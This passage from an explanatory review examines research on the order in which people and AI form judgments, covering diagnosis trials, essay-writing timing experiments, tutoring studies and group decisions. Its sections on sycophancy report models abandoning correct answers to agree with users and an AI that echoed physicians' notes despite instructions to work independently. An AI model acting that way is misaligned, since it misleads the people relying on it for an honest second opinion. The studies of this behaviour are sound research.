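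The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.026) but amounts to only about a third of a point out of four. The test also treated each case as a separate observation, although physicians completed about four cases each, so the p-value is probably too low. Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as exploratory.

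Physicians who wrote out the evidence first didn't score better for evidence either, as the two groups differed by only 0.4 points. But the AI-first group could borrow the AI's evidence, so similar scores don't mean that the groups reasoned equally well. No group recorded a diagnosis without reasons, so the trial can't isolate the effect of writing the reasons.

Physicians who wrote their own answers first were still willing to change them. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 8%. The veterinary radiologists hardly changed their answers, but their AI gave them no reasons to. The physicians also had more to gain, because the AI was better at these cases than they were.

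### Accuracy without planted errors

Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's output and didn't count how many of its mistakes physicians accepted. Their scores measure accuracy and can't be converted into measures of overreliance or underreliance. In some of the 8% of cases that got worse, the physician may have accepted bad advice, but a physician's own second thoughts could have the same effect.

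The missing measurement is a bigger problem because deference would have raised scores in this trial. A physician who copied the AI's top three diagnoses, its evidence and its first three next steps would have averaged about 87%, higher than either group's average. The AI-first group may therefore have scored higher because they used the AI more intelligently or because they copied more of its output.

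One physician did notice that the AI had written that a patient had a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. We can't tell from this one case how many physicians missed similar errors.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial that did use planted errors. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Researchers randomly assigned them to receive suggestions with or without deliberate, clinically significant errors. The physicians who received the flawed suggestions did significantly worse, despite their training. The trial didn't vary whether the physician or the AI went first. Putting the same errors into both of Everett and colleagues' workflows would show whether writing first protects physicians from them.

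### A second opinion that repeats the first

The AI's instructions were to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but a member of the research team running the sessions noticed that it didn't seem to be doing so. Everett and colleagues then compared the AI's supposedly independent lists with physicians' first diagnoses in 58 cases, 29 from each group.

The AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases in the physician-first group and 3% in the AI-first group. Physicians in the AI-first group had written nothing before they saw the AI's list, so the 3% comes from comparing the AI's lists in that group with diagnoses that physicians in the other group had written for the same cases. It is therefore a measure of how often the AI and a physician agreed completely when neither had seen the other's work.

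These percentages represent 14 cases and one case, from only two of the six case descriptions. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, provides much stronger evidence for the finding. They took 67 of the physicians' written answers from the trial and ran GPT-4o on each case 20 times with the physician's notes and 20 times without.

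| | AI saw only the case | AI also saw the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: all of the physician's diagnoses on the AI's list | 3% | 48% |
| Trial: all of the physician's next steps on the AI's list | 24% | 52% |
| Simulation: at least three diagnoses in common | 8.3% | 79.4% |
| Simulation: at least three next steps in common | 12.6% | 75.2% |

This matters because agreement between two opinions is useful evidence only if one hasn't shaped the other. Suppose a physician is 50% sure of a diagnosis, and an independent AI would list it in 80% of cases where the diagnosis is right and 20% where it is wrong. If the AI lists it, the physician can be 80% sure. Now suppose the AI has read the physician's notes and would list the diagnosis in 98% of cases where it is right and 90% where it is wrong. The AI's agreement should then raise the physician's confidence only to 52%, but the physician would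 see the same diagnosis on the screen in both cases. In the physician-first group, 97% said that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses, probably in part because the recommendations repeated their own ideas.

A physician's notes can also improve the AI's answer or make it worse. Lopez and colleagues tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases, using notes the researchers had prepared. When the notes included the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often than they did without notes, though some of that gain came from copying the notes. When the notes left it out, the models listed it 5.4 points less often on average. The loss was about 30 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model. The models tended to amplify whatever reasoning they were given, which is a flaw in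 a second opinion because a physician needs one most when the first opinion is wrong.

Everett and colleagues suggest that physicians who see the AI's analysis first may anchor on it, and that an AI anchors on the physician's analysis if it sees that first. The veterinary radiologists seem to have anchored on the AI's analysis. Anchoring by the AI is a problem in classrooms too, since the Qatar groups had to show ChatGPT their diagrams for it to criticise them.

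### Sycophancy in language models

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to go along with a user's stated view, even a wrong one. Researchers usually attribute it to training on people's ratings of answers, because people like to be agreed with. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue instead, in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, that models treat anything in the conversation as evidence and often give a user's bare assertion too much weight. In their experiments, models moved towards a user's wrong answer by about the same amount whether the user or only a private grader would see the reply, which is hard to explain as flattery. If they are right, a physician's draft diagnosis influences the model in much the same way as a test result does.

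The effect varies greatly between models. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted answers suggested by the user 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. But Opus 5 also accepted suggestions from apparently reliable sources, such as textbooks, only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions that made models defer less to users also made them less responsive to good sources. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model can score well on tests of sycophancy by rarely changing its answers.

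Medical studies find the same tendency. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), nine models diagnosed cases while a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis without adding any new symptoms. The models adopted the wrong diagnosis 23.2% of the time, and 32.1% of the time when it was close to the right one. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the models behind the free versions of two popular chatbots, adopted the close ones less often, in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations respectively. A physician who is wrong is more likely to suggest a diagnosis close to the right one than an invented disease or a condition of the wrong organ.

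Language models may agree with physicians more often than with their patients. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials on five models that anyone can download. When a user disputed a correct answer, the models gave in 9% of the time if the user claimed to be a physician and 5% if the user was a layperson.

How users word their views also affects a model's replies. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026) that three models gave much more sycophantic replies to a claim than to a question with the same content, and that sycophancy increased as the user sounded more certain. Having the model turn the claim into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. *SWAY* (2026) found that telling models to ignore the user's premise left most of the effect in place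 and made some models worse. The instruction in Everett and colleagues' trial failed in a similar way.

Lopez and colleagues had more success when they added a line to the notes in which the physician expressed a lack of confidence in the reasoning. Three models then recovered most or all of the accuracy they had lost to bad notes, and they still benefited from good notes. Adding such a line is an easy precaution for someone who has to share a draft, but withholding the draft is more reliable because the model then can't give it too much weight.

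### Withholding the notes

When the model answers and when the physician reads its answer are separate choices. Neither has to anchor the other, although Everett and colleagues' two groups make it look as though one must. A physician can write down a diagnosis, withhold it from the model until the model has answered, and only then compare the two.

In an invented case, a 72-year-old woman has had headaches for six weeks, her jaw aches when she chews, and a blood test shows marked inflammation. Her physician suspects a jaw-joint disorder because chewing brings on the pain. He writes this down, adds migraine and sinusitis as alternatives, and notes that a jaw-joint disorder wouldn't explain the blood test.

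If he pastes all of this into a chatbot, its list may well include his three diagnoses, and he may take that as support. Instead, he gives it only the patient's age, symptoms and test results, and asks for the most likely diagnoses with the evidence for and against each. The chatbot puts giant cell arteritis first, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness without quick treatment.

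He then compares the two lists himself. He knows where to look because his notes include a blood test he couldn't explain, and giant cell arteritis accounts for it. If he changes his mind, it is for a reason he has checked against the case, so he isn't deferring. If the chatbot had suggested a jaw-joint disorder unprompted, its agreement would also have been some evidence for his diagnosis.

The comparison can still go wrong if the physician makes it by arguing with the chatbot. Ping and colleagues found that models accepted a false claim in 7% of trials when it challenged a correct answer they had already given, and in 2.5% when it was part of the original question. (They note that an earlier study, *SycEval*, found the opposite.) In Lopez and colleagues' simulations, GPT-4o dropped a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when a clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Versions of GPT-5 with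 extended reasoning did so only about 6% of the time, but when they were wrong, they accepted a correct argument only about 27% of the time. Whether a model changes its answer when challenged therefore depends heavily on the model and may reveal little about the patient. The physician would do better to ask which findings count for and against every diagnosis on the two lists, without saying which ones are his.

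The physician should give the model the facts but not his opinions. This was easy in the trial, where a prepared description contained everything anyone knew about the patient. At work, the physician decides what to type. If he is already convinced that the jaw joint is to blame, he might leave out the blood test, and the model's answer would then reflect his view even though he never stated it.

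No trial has compared physicians who withhold their notes from the AI with physicians who share them. Lopez and colleagues tested the model's half of the procedure but didn't measure what physicians then decide. They recommend getting the AI's list before entering one's own reasoning when a model is prone to agree. In Everett and colleagues' trial, some of the six physicians who broke the rules withheld their notes by accident because they pasted in only the case, but the analysis doesn't separate their results. On a demonstration website called *Diagnostic Teammate*, the AI and the clinician each answer before seeing the other's list, which shows that the procedure is easy to build.

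Keeping the model's diagnosis independent of the physician's may not be enough. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, models worked from hospital admission records, and physicians answered a second time after seeing the output. When that output was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't help. Withholding notes from the model stops a physician's mistakes from spreading to it, but the physician still has to recognise the model's mistakes.

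## Writing a reasoned decision with early or late access to AI

In the physicians' trial, copying the AI would have raised participants' scores, and nobody tested what they could do without it afterwards. Thinking first could change how much people defer, how good their work is, and how much they remember or learn from it, but improving one would not necessarily improve the others. A student who pastes in a chatbot's excellent paragraph hands in good work, but has deferred completely and may soon forget what it said. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (Fan and Liu, 2026) cites a randomised study of 117 university students in which ChatGPT improved essays but did not significantly improve students' knowledge.

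In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 online participants write up a decision. They varied when an AI was available and how long participants had, and measured the finished work and participants' memory.

### A decision about polluted water

Each participant played a member of a city council. A company had contaminated the local water and was offering to help deal with it if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants had to write an essay justifying their decision to accept or refuse, using only seven documents of uneven quality. These included a map of the contamination, a government brochure on the chemical, a leaked company estimate of the cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday.

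A chatbot running GPT-4o could answer questions about the documents. One group had it for the first third of the time, one for the final third, one throughout and one not at all. About half the participants had 10 minutes and the rest had 30. In a pilot study without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average.

An essay earned a point for each argument that matched one on a list of valid arguments, each reference to a document and each comment on how far to trust a source. It lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. An essay that made four valid arguments against the offer and one for it, cited two documents, called the pamphlet biased and repeated one argument once would score 5 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 7. A language model graded the essays, and one of the researchers checked 100 participants' essays by hand. The model and the researcher agreed 94.7% of the time on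 whether a particular argument was present.

One-sidedness, which Zhi and colleagues call "myside bias", is the difference between the number of valid arguments for and against the offer. In the example it is 4 − 1 = 3. A low score can mean that the writer considered both sides or that the writer had little to say, since an essay with a single argument scores 1.

After handing in their essays, participants wrote down the main idea of each document from memory. They got one point for each correct summary and half a point for each partly correct one, up to a maximum of seven.

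### Ten minutes and thirty minutes

| Average | AI early | AI throughout | AI late | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Valid arguments, 30 minutes | 4.56 | 4.42 | 5.25 | 5.12 |
| One-sidedness, 30 minutes | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 4.41 |
| Recall score, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

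The people who had the AI from the start wrote the best essays when given 10 minutes, but those who started alone did best with 30 minutes. According to the paper's abstract, having the AI from the start improved performance under time pressure but impaired it when there was enough time.

There is good evidence that the effect of timing depended on how long people had (p < 0.001 for the interaction). The evidence from individual comparisons is much weaker. With 10 minutes, early and continuous access both beat late access, but neither was significantly better than no AI. With 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly, and the body of the paper calls the pattern a "trend".

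The abstract's wording is still defensible. With 30 minutes, the two groups that started with the AI averaged about 4.6 and the two that started alone about 5.8. Judging by the reported standard errors, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, although Zhi and colleagues tested pairs of groups and not this combination. But half of the people who started alone never used an AI, so the gap is better evidence of harm from starting with AI than of benefit from thinking before consulting it.

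The comparison between late access and no AI gives less support to such routines. With 30 minutes, the late-access group scored 5.77 on average and the group without AI scored 5.76. Ten minutes with a chatbot that had been given every document added almost nothing to the average score of people who had already thought for 20 minutes. If the late-access group did better than the early-access group, it was because of the work they did before they could use the AI.

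The essays from the late group with 10 minutes contained 2.58 valid arguments on average but scored only 1.86, so the penalties must have outweighed the points for citing and assessing documents. The early group's essays contained 3.72 arguments and scored 3.80. Some of the early group's lead may therefore reflect tidier writing rather than better reasoning. People who stop writing to consult a chatbot in the last three minutes have little time left to fix their mistakes.

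### Why early access wasted the extra time

With 30 minutes instead of 10, the late group scored 3.91 points higher and the no-AI group 3.01. The group with continuous access gained 1.22 points, and the early group gained 0.71, which was not significant. The early group's result is odd, because both it and the late group had 20 minutes without the AI.

Zhi and colleagues suggest that the AI's first replies anchored people, and the logs offer some support for this. People with continuous access opened 2.4 documents on average while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without AI. Most participants with early access didn't ask the chatbot to decide for them. They mainly used it to check facts or summarise documents, which most teachers would consider sensible, but its replies may still have determined which documents and arguments they thought about afterwards.

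Participants with continuous access seem to have written weaker essays because they were satisfied too soon. When they had 30 minutes, the chatbot gave them an average of 6.73 valid arguments, but they used fewer than that in total. Someone who copied every argument would have had more than the average writer in any group, so copying doesn't explain the weaker essays. The experiment may also exaggerate the problem, because it kept everyone on the page until the time ran out. At work, a person who was happy with an essay after 12 minutes would have moved on to something else, and the scores don't account for the time saved.

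Zhi and colleagues also report that, with the extra time, people who started with the AI gave almost no more arguments of their own, meaning ones the chatbot hadn't mentioned to them. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a chatbot that lists more arguments is more likely to list one the person would have thought of anyway, and people with continuous access saw nearly twice as many arguments in 30 minutes as in 10.

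### Balance borrowed from the AI

Late access did improve one measure, one-sidedness. With 30 minutes, the late group's essays scored 3.42, significantly lower than the 4.41 for essays written without AI, and contained about as many arguments. If every argument was either for or against the offer, the average essay in the late group had about 0.9 arguments for the side its author mostly opposed, compared with about 0.4 in the average essay written without AI. Continuous access also reduced one-sidedness significantly, but part of that reduction came from the essays having fewer arguments overall.

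Fifteen of the 48 people in the late group became less one-sided during their ten minutes with the chatbot. One of them, who had already written an essay against the offer, asked the chatbot whether the city should accept it and received a list of pros and cons. The final essay had a new sentence about financial relief, an end to litigation and lower costs, in wording close to the chatbot's.

The participant may have discovered a good objection, or may equally have deferred to the AI, adding the sentence without considering whether it was true or how much it mattered. The score would be the same either way, because it only counts the arguments on each side. Similarly, a teacher who sees more balanced essays after introducing late access can't tell from the balance alone whether students weighed the arguments.

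The experiment couldn't have measured overreliance, because participants had few or no wrong statements to accept. Zhi and colleagues never caught the chatbot misrepresenting a document in their tests and pilots. The late group's habits still give some reason for concern. Among those with 30 minutes, the most common approach, described by 31%, was to use the chatbot to validate arguments they had already formed. As the physicians' trial showed, a chatbot that has seen someone's opinion may repeat it.

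### Three ideas before the AI

In *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 60 participants thought of points to support a health claim, though Zhi and colleagues list it as a study of creative writing. One claim was that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half the participants could use GPT-4 from the start. The other half had to write three ideas of their own before they could open it.

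The group that started alone submitted 5.6 ideas on average, compared with 3.9 for the group that started with the AI. This difference was not quite significant (p = 0.063) and was partly a result of the rules. Everyone had to submit at least three ideas, and the people who started alone had met that minimum before they saw the AI, so any ideas they took from it were extra.

The ideas of people who started alone overlapped significantly less with the AI's suggestions. Qin and colleagues treat overlap as a sign of reliance, which is reasonable up to a point, but people who started alone could not have copied the ideas they had before they could use the AI. The measure also adds up an idea's similarity to every suggestion the person received, so it tends to rise with the number of suggestions, and people who had the AI for longer may have asked for more. The variety of each person's ideas did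 not differ significantly between the groups.

The clearest differences were in how people felt about their work. People who started alone rated their ownership of the result at 5.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for those who started with the AI. Those who started alone also felt more in control and more confident of their creative ability. One person who had the AI from the start wrote that it had done all the writing and "I just read it to make sure that it makes sense". That comes close to describing deference, but Qin and colleagues had told participants not to worry about whether their ideas were factual, so accepting a false one was not a mistake in this task.

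### What people remember and learn

People who have an AI from the start may remember less of what they worked on. In the water experiment, participants with 30 minutes and no AI scored 2.99 out of seven on recall. Those with continuous access scored significantly lower, at 2.03. Those with early access scored 2.23, but the difference fell just short of significance. Continuous access also made people worse at judging which documents to trust (34% of judgements correct, against 44% without AI). When Zhi and colleagues asked participants to rate their own critical thinking, the ratings hardly differed between the groups, so participants don't seem to have noticed these effects.

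The late-access group scored in between, at 2.56, and did not differ significantly from any other group. So the experiment gives fair evidence that working without AI helps people remember what they have read, but it doesn't establish that they keep this benefit if they use AI at the end. The timing of access made no significant difference on a separate set of true-or-false questions about the documents.

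The evidence on learning is better in mathematics. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, had people practise school-level problems with different kinds of help and then solve similar ones without help. In the first of two experiments, which had about 1,200 participants, some people attempted each practice problem before seeing the answer and others saw the answer first. Some saw only the answer, while others also got an explanation from GPT-4.

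One type of problem asked for the average speed of a trip with several parts. Suppose a cyclist rides up a hill at 10 km/h and back down at 30 km/h. Many people will say that the average is 20 km/h. One version of GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to act as a tutor, suggested making up a convenient distance. If the hill is 30 km long, the cyclist takes three hours to go up and one to come down, which is 60 km in four hours, or 15 km/h. A person who has already answered 20 can see from this explanation where the mistake was, while someone who reads it before trying the problem may agree without thinking it through.

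Explanations from an AI helped people learn, and they helped most when people had tried the problem first. According to EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, a summary on an education software company's blog, accuracy on the test was more than 10% higher for people who tried first and then saw an explanation than for people who saw the explanation first. According to the same summary, trying first also helped people who only ever saw the answer. The benefit therefore seems to come from attempting the problem, whatever help follows, and would probably be similar with a textbook. Kumar and colleagues also found that, among people who got help before trying the problem, those who read an explanation learned more than those who saw only the answer.

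In the second experiment, some of GPT-4's explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who saw these learned less than people who saw correct explanations, but more than people who saw only the right answer. Kumar and colleagues conclude that some errors may do less harm than people have assumed. For example, an explanation can teach a student to make up a convenient distance even if it then adds the hours wrongly. But these results concern what people could do on the next problem, and a person may learn a useful method while also believing a wrong answer. The first experiment also can't show whether the advantage of trying first would last until an exam, because people did only two practice problems and two test problems, with a one-minute game in between. In the Michigan trial, writing first brought no significant advantage on the end-of-course test.

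A much-publicised study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also provides evidence on the order of AI use, though less than people often suppose. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues had 54 people write essays in three sessions with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without it and those who had worked unaided used it for the first time. Those who had started unaided remembered more of what they wrote and showed more widespread connections between brain regions.

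With nine people on each side, a few unusual participants could have produced these differences. One side also used ChatGPT in that session while the other didn't, so the results can't isolate the effect of what they had done earlier. People who had written unaided three times had more practice at it than people doing so for the first time, and people opening ChatGPT for the first time in the study may have been more alert because it was new. Nobody stayed in their original condition for comparison. Since the sessions took place on different days, the study provides little evidence about whether a student should think for twenty minutes before opening a chatbot.

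### Working against the clock

People who are short of time have the most to gain from an AI but are the least able to check it. To study this, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants estimated again with an AI's figure on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

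The AI helped on average. Without the countdown, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and with the countdown it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. Rosbach and colleagues measured the AI's influence with a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI's figure| + |final − first|)

A pathologist who estimated 40% alone and 50% after seeing the AI's estimate of 60% would have a weight of 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. The average weight was 0.51. The countdown raised it from 0.48 to 0.54, a small but statistically significant increase.

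These figures probably overstate the AI's influence. Two estimates of the same image made two weeks apart would differ somewhat even without AI, and this formula counts any difference as movement towards the AI's figure. A pathologist who went from 40% to 30% when the AI said 60% would have a weight of 0.25, despite moving away from the AI's figure. Rushed estimates were also less accurate and may have been more erratic, which could explain some of the rise under time pressure.

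The countdown did not make people abandon right answers more often. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. Participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) both with and without the countdown. This is not an overreliance rate, because the 280 assessments include those where the AI was right. After these switches, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, but there were too few cases to show a difference reliably. Some earlier studies found that people relied on automated advice more when they were rushed, and others found that they relied on it less.

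All the pathologists worked alone in the first round and saw the AI's figure from the start in the second, so the experiment doesn't show whether recording an estimate just before seeing the figure would have protected them. The 10-second countdown for each image was also artificial, because pathologists at work usually feel rushed by the number of cases waiting.

Fan and Liu interviewed 18 university students about how their use of AI had developed. Two associated deadlines with thinking less for themselves or relying more on AI. Two others said they thought about a problem before turning to AI, and one of them asked for help only when stuck. Four recollections are too few to show how common either habit is, but they suggest that a student who normally thinks first may stop doing so when a deadline is close.

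Requiring students to think first would not necessarily help them with the task at hand. In the water experiment, people with 10 minutes who had to wait for the AI scored about half as much as those who had it at the start, and 38% of those who waited reported making little or no use of it. A teacher who sets a ten-minute task and keeps the chatbot closed for the first seven minutes may get hurried essays from students who didn't have enough time to think properly or to use the AI.

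## Groups that deliberate before or after AI advice

The people in the diagnosis, writing and meal experiments used the AI alone. In an experiment that compared groups with individuals, groups followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This result doesn't support a teacher's hope that students who talk before they open a chatbot will notice mistakes a single student would miss.

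### Predicting reoffending alone or together

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, recruited 326 people online to predict whether real defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. Participants read a short profile of each defendant, with details such as age, race, current charge and earlier crimes. Next to the profile they saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used to assess this risk.

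Everyone practised on eight cases and learned after each one whether the defendant had reoffended. Then 93 people judged six more cases alone, while 233 people judged them in 92 groups of two or three. The groups talked in a text chatroom and had to agree on an answer. Nobody recorded a private answer first. The AI's prediction was on the screen from the start and was also the first message in every group's chat.

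| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | 60% | 73% |
| Overreliance | 53% | 68% |
| Underreliance | 37% | 24% |

The differences in reliance were all statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. In a pilot study, people who judged the same defendants without AI made the same judgment as the AI in only 42% of cases, so the AI probably influenced both individuals and groups, and influenced groups more.

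COMPAS was right on only 57% of these defendants, so the groups' extra reliance on it neither helped nor hurt their accuracy much. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same changes in overreliance and underreliance would have raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. But the groups were no better at telling when to believe the AI. They accepted its correct predictions 8 points more often than its incorrect ones, compared with 10 points for individuals.

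Groups had some advantages. When they correctly rejected a wrong prediction, they rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals. Their accuracy was also more even across races. Individuals judged 48% of Black defendants and 62% of white defendants correctly, while groups judged 57% and 59% correctly. The gap narrowed partly because groups did slightly worse on white defendants. Chiang and colleagues found no significant difference on their two other main measures of fairness, so the narrower gap could be due to chance.

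After learning the outcomes, participants divided the credit or blame for each decision between themselves, the AI and any teammates. On a scale where 1 is an equal share, people in groups gave the AI 0.96 of the credit for right decisions, compared with 0.89 from individuals, and took less for themselves. Groups and individuals didn't differ significantly in how much they blamed the AI for wrong decisions, so there was no sign that groups relied on the AI more because they planned to blame it for mistakes.

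### The AI as tiebreaker

Judging from the chat logs, a simpler reason may be that groups used the AI's prediction to start or settle their discussions. When two members of one group disagreed about whether a man charged with grand theft would reoffend, a third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Other groups opened with the AI's prediction and spent the discussion deciding whether it was reasonable, and some members posted it again to remind the others.

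Tiebreaking alone could produce nearly all of the extra reliance. Suppose each group member was as inclined to follow the AI as the average individual, groups of three went with the majority, and pairs who disagreed adopted the AI's answer. With this experiment's 49 groups of three and 43 pairs, groups would have accepted 77% of the AI's correct predictions and 65% of its wrong ones. The real groups accepted 76% and 68%. The calculation is crude, because it treats all cases as equally hard and ignores that many pairs had started as groups of three. But it shows that groups can defer more even if discussion makes no one more trusting, because a pair that rejects the AI only when both members want to will seldom reject it.

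A group that has to agree therefore needs another way to settle disagreements, such as the arbitration that breast screening services use when two readers differ. A teacher could instead let students hand in different answers after the discussion.

Groups did overrule the AI when one member had a definite objection. In one chat, a member pointed out that the defendant's only earlier offence was as a juvenile, and the others immediately agreed that he wouldn't reoffend. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups follow the AI unless someone has a strong opinion. Strong opinions are a less reliable safeguard here than they would be in a physics class, because nobody in the chatroom could prove what a defendant would do.

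### Logic puzzles, with the AI before or after discussion

The closest test of whether groups should talk before they consult an AI is *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues. They gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles with definite answers, such as anagrams and finding the odd one out among pairs of numbers. The students thought they were getting help from a system like ChatGPT, but the researchers had written its answers and explanations in advance. The answers were right on the first nine puzzles, to win the students' trust, and wrong on six of the last ten.

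Every student spent a minute on each puzzle and recorded a private answer. What happened in the next two minutes depended on the condition:

- **Talk-first teams** of four discussed the puzzle for a minute and agreed on an answer. They then saw the AI's answer and had another minute to agree on a final one.
- **AI-first teams** of four saw the AI's answer and then had two minutes to discuss it and agree.
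- **Individuals** saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to decide alone.

Natali and colleagues counted a team as misled if it started with the right answer, saw a wrong one from the AI and ended up wrong. They counted a team as rejecting good advice if it started with a wrong answer, saw the right one from the AI and stayed wrong. These categories resemble overreliance and underreliance, but leave out cases where the team and the AI agreed from the start.

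| Right answers | Talk-first teams | AI-first teams | Individuals with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' private answers, combined by confidence | 50% | 58% | – |
| After discussion without AI | 58% | – | – |
| Final answer | 75% | 79% | 69% |

The AI scored 68% by itself. Teams that talked before consulting the AI were misled less often than teams that consulted it first, but they also rejected good advice more often. The veterinary radiologists who recorded their findings first showed the same trade-off. Natali and colleagues report only the direction of these differences, without rates or significance tests.

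There were too few teams to conclude much more. The paper reports six teams, but its error counts fit seven, with four talking first and three seeing the AI's answer first. If so, at six wrong AI answers per team, the talk-first teams could have been misled 24 times and the AI-first teams 18 times, or fewer if we exclude cases where the team was already wrong.

The two orders also differed in ways that would affect the comparison even with hundreds of teams. Talk-first teams had half as long to consider the AI's answer. They also started from an answer that four people had just agreed on, whereas AI-first teams started from a confidence-weighted combination of private answers, which some members may not have shared. A team is more likely to abandon an answer that one or two of its members never believed. The team may even abandon it because a classmate argued well for a wrong answer, and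 the study would still count the team as misled by the AI.

Natali and colleagues suggest that talking first can entrench a team's view and leave the AI with little influence. Their abstract also calls deliberation with peers the most powerful booster of performance, but their figures don't support that. We can separate the effect of discussion from that of AI advice only in the teams that talked first. Discussion cut their errors from 38 to 32, and the AI's answer, with another minute to talk, cut them to 19.

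The study gives somewhat better evidence that discussion can protect people from a wrong AI. Across both orders, the AI misled teams significantly less often than it misled individuals, and teams were about as likely as individuals to reject good advice. The opposite happened with the defendants. The puzzles may explain the difference, because a student who has seen the pattern can show it to the others. The private answers, the larger teams, or meeting in person may also have helped.

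### Pairs with incomplete information

A group that uses AI well on a task can use it badly when the same task is less certain. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, asked 128 pairs of strangers to find the most efficient of ten travel routes. Each person chose a route privately, and the pair then shared and discussed their choices in a chat, saw an AI's suggestion, and agreed on a final route. Each pair did this three times, and the AI was wrong once.

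Half the pairs had exact information, such as how bad the traffic would be. The rest had only ranges or probabilities for things that could change.

| | Exact information | Uncertain information |
|---|---|---|
| Right private choices | 87% | 45% |
| Right final choices | 91% | 51% |
| Agreement with the AI | 65% | 43% |

Pairs with exact information agreed with the AI about as often as it was right, and nearly always chose the right route. Pairs with uncertain information needed help more but agreed with the AI less, 43% of the time. Two of the AI's three suggestions were right, so these pairs must have rejected at least a third of the right ones. They would have scored 67% by following every suggestion.

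These pairs had already discussed and chosen a route before they saw the AI's suggestion, which may be why they were slow to give up their choice. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju didn't test another order, so this is only a guess. Each pair also saw AI suggestions for only three routes, so they had little chance to learn how good the AI was. The more complicated routes, which had eight factors to weigh instead of four, also lowered accuracy, but agreement with the AI didn't change significantly.

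### One voice against the AI

A group protects its members from wrong AI advice only if somebody disagrees with the advice. But in Lu and colleagues' experiments on film reviews, second opinions that disagreed with the AI without giving reasons made people less willing to follow it even when it was right. It made no significant difference whether the researchers said the second opinion came from another person or another AI, so people seem to have responded to the disagreement rather than its source. Lu and colleagues suggest that people used the second opinions to judge roughly how good the AI was, instead of working out who was right about each review.

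People in this experiment followed the AI less after hearing from a peer, while Chiang and colleagues' groups followed it more. One important difference is that each person judging film reviews made the final decision alone, so they didn't have to settle any disagreement, though it could still make them doubt the AI.

Disagreement among AI systems has a similar effect. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people each made 50 predictions about someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They recorded an answer and then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. On income and dating, people answered more accurately with three advisers than with one, but five gave no further improvement.

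The table shows how people with three advisers responded when the majority of the advisers disagreed with their first answer.

| | All three advisers agreed | One adviser dissented |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept a right answer against wrong advice** | | |
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |
| **Switched from a wrong answer to right advice** | | |
| Income | 90% | 46% |
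| Reoffending | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% |

All these people had answered before they saw any advice, but this did little to protect them from being swayed by a unanimous panel. On the income questions, they gave up about four in five of their right answers when all three advisers were wrong. A single dissenter led them to keep more of their answers, both right and wrong.

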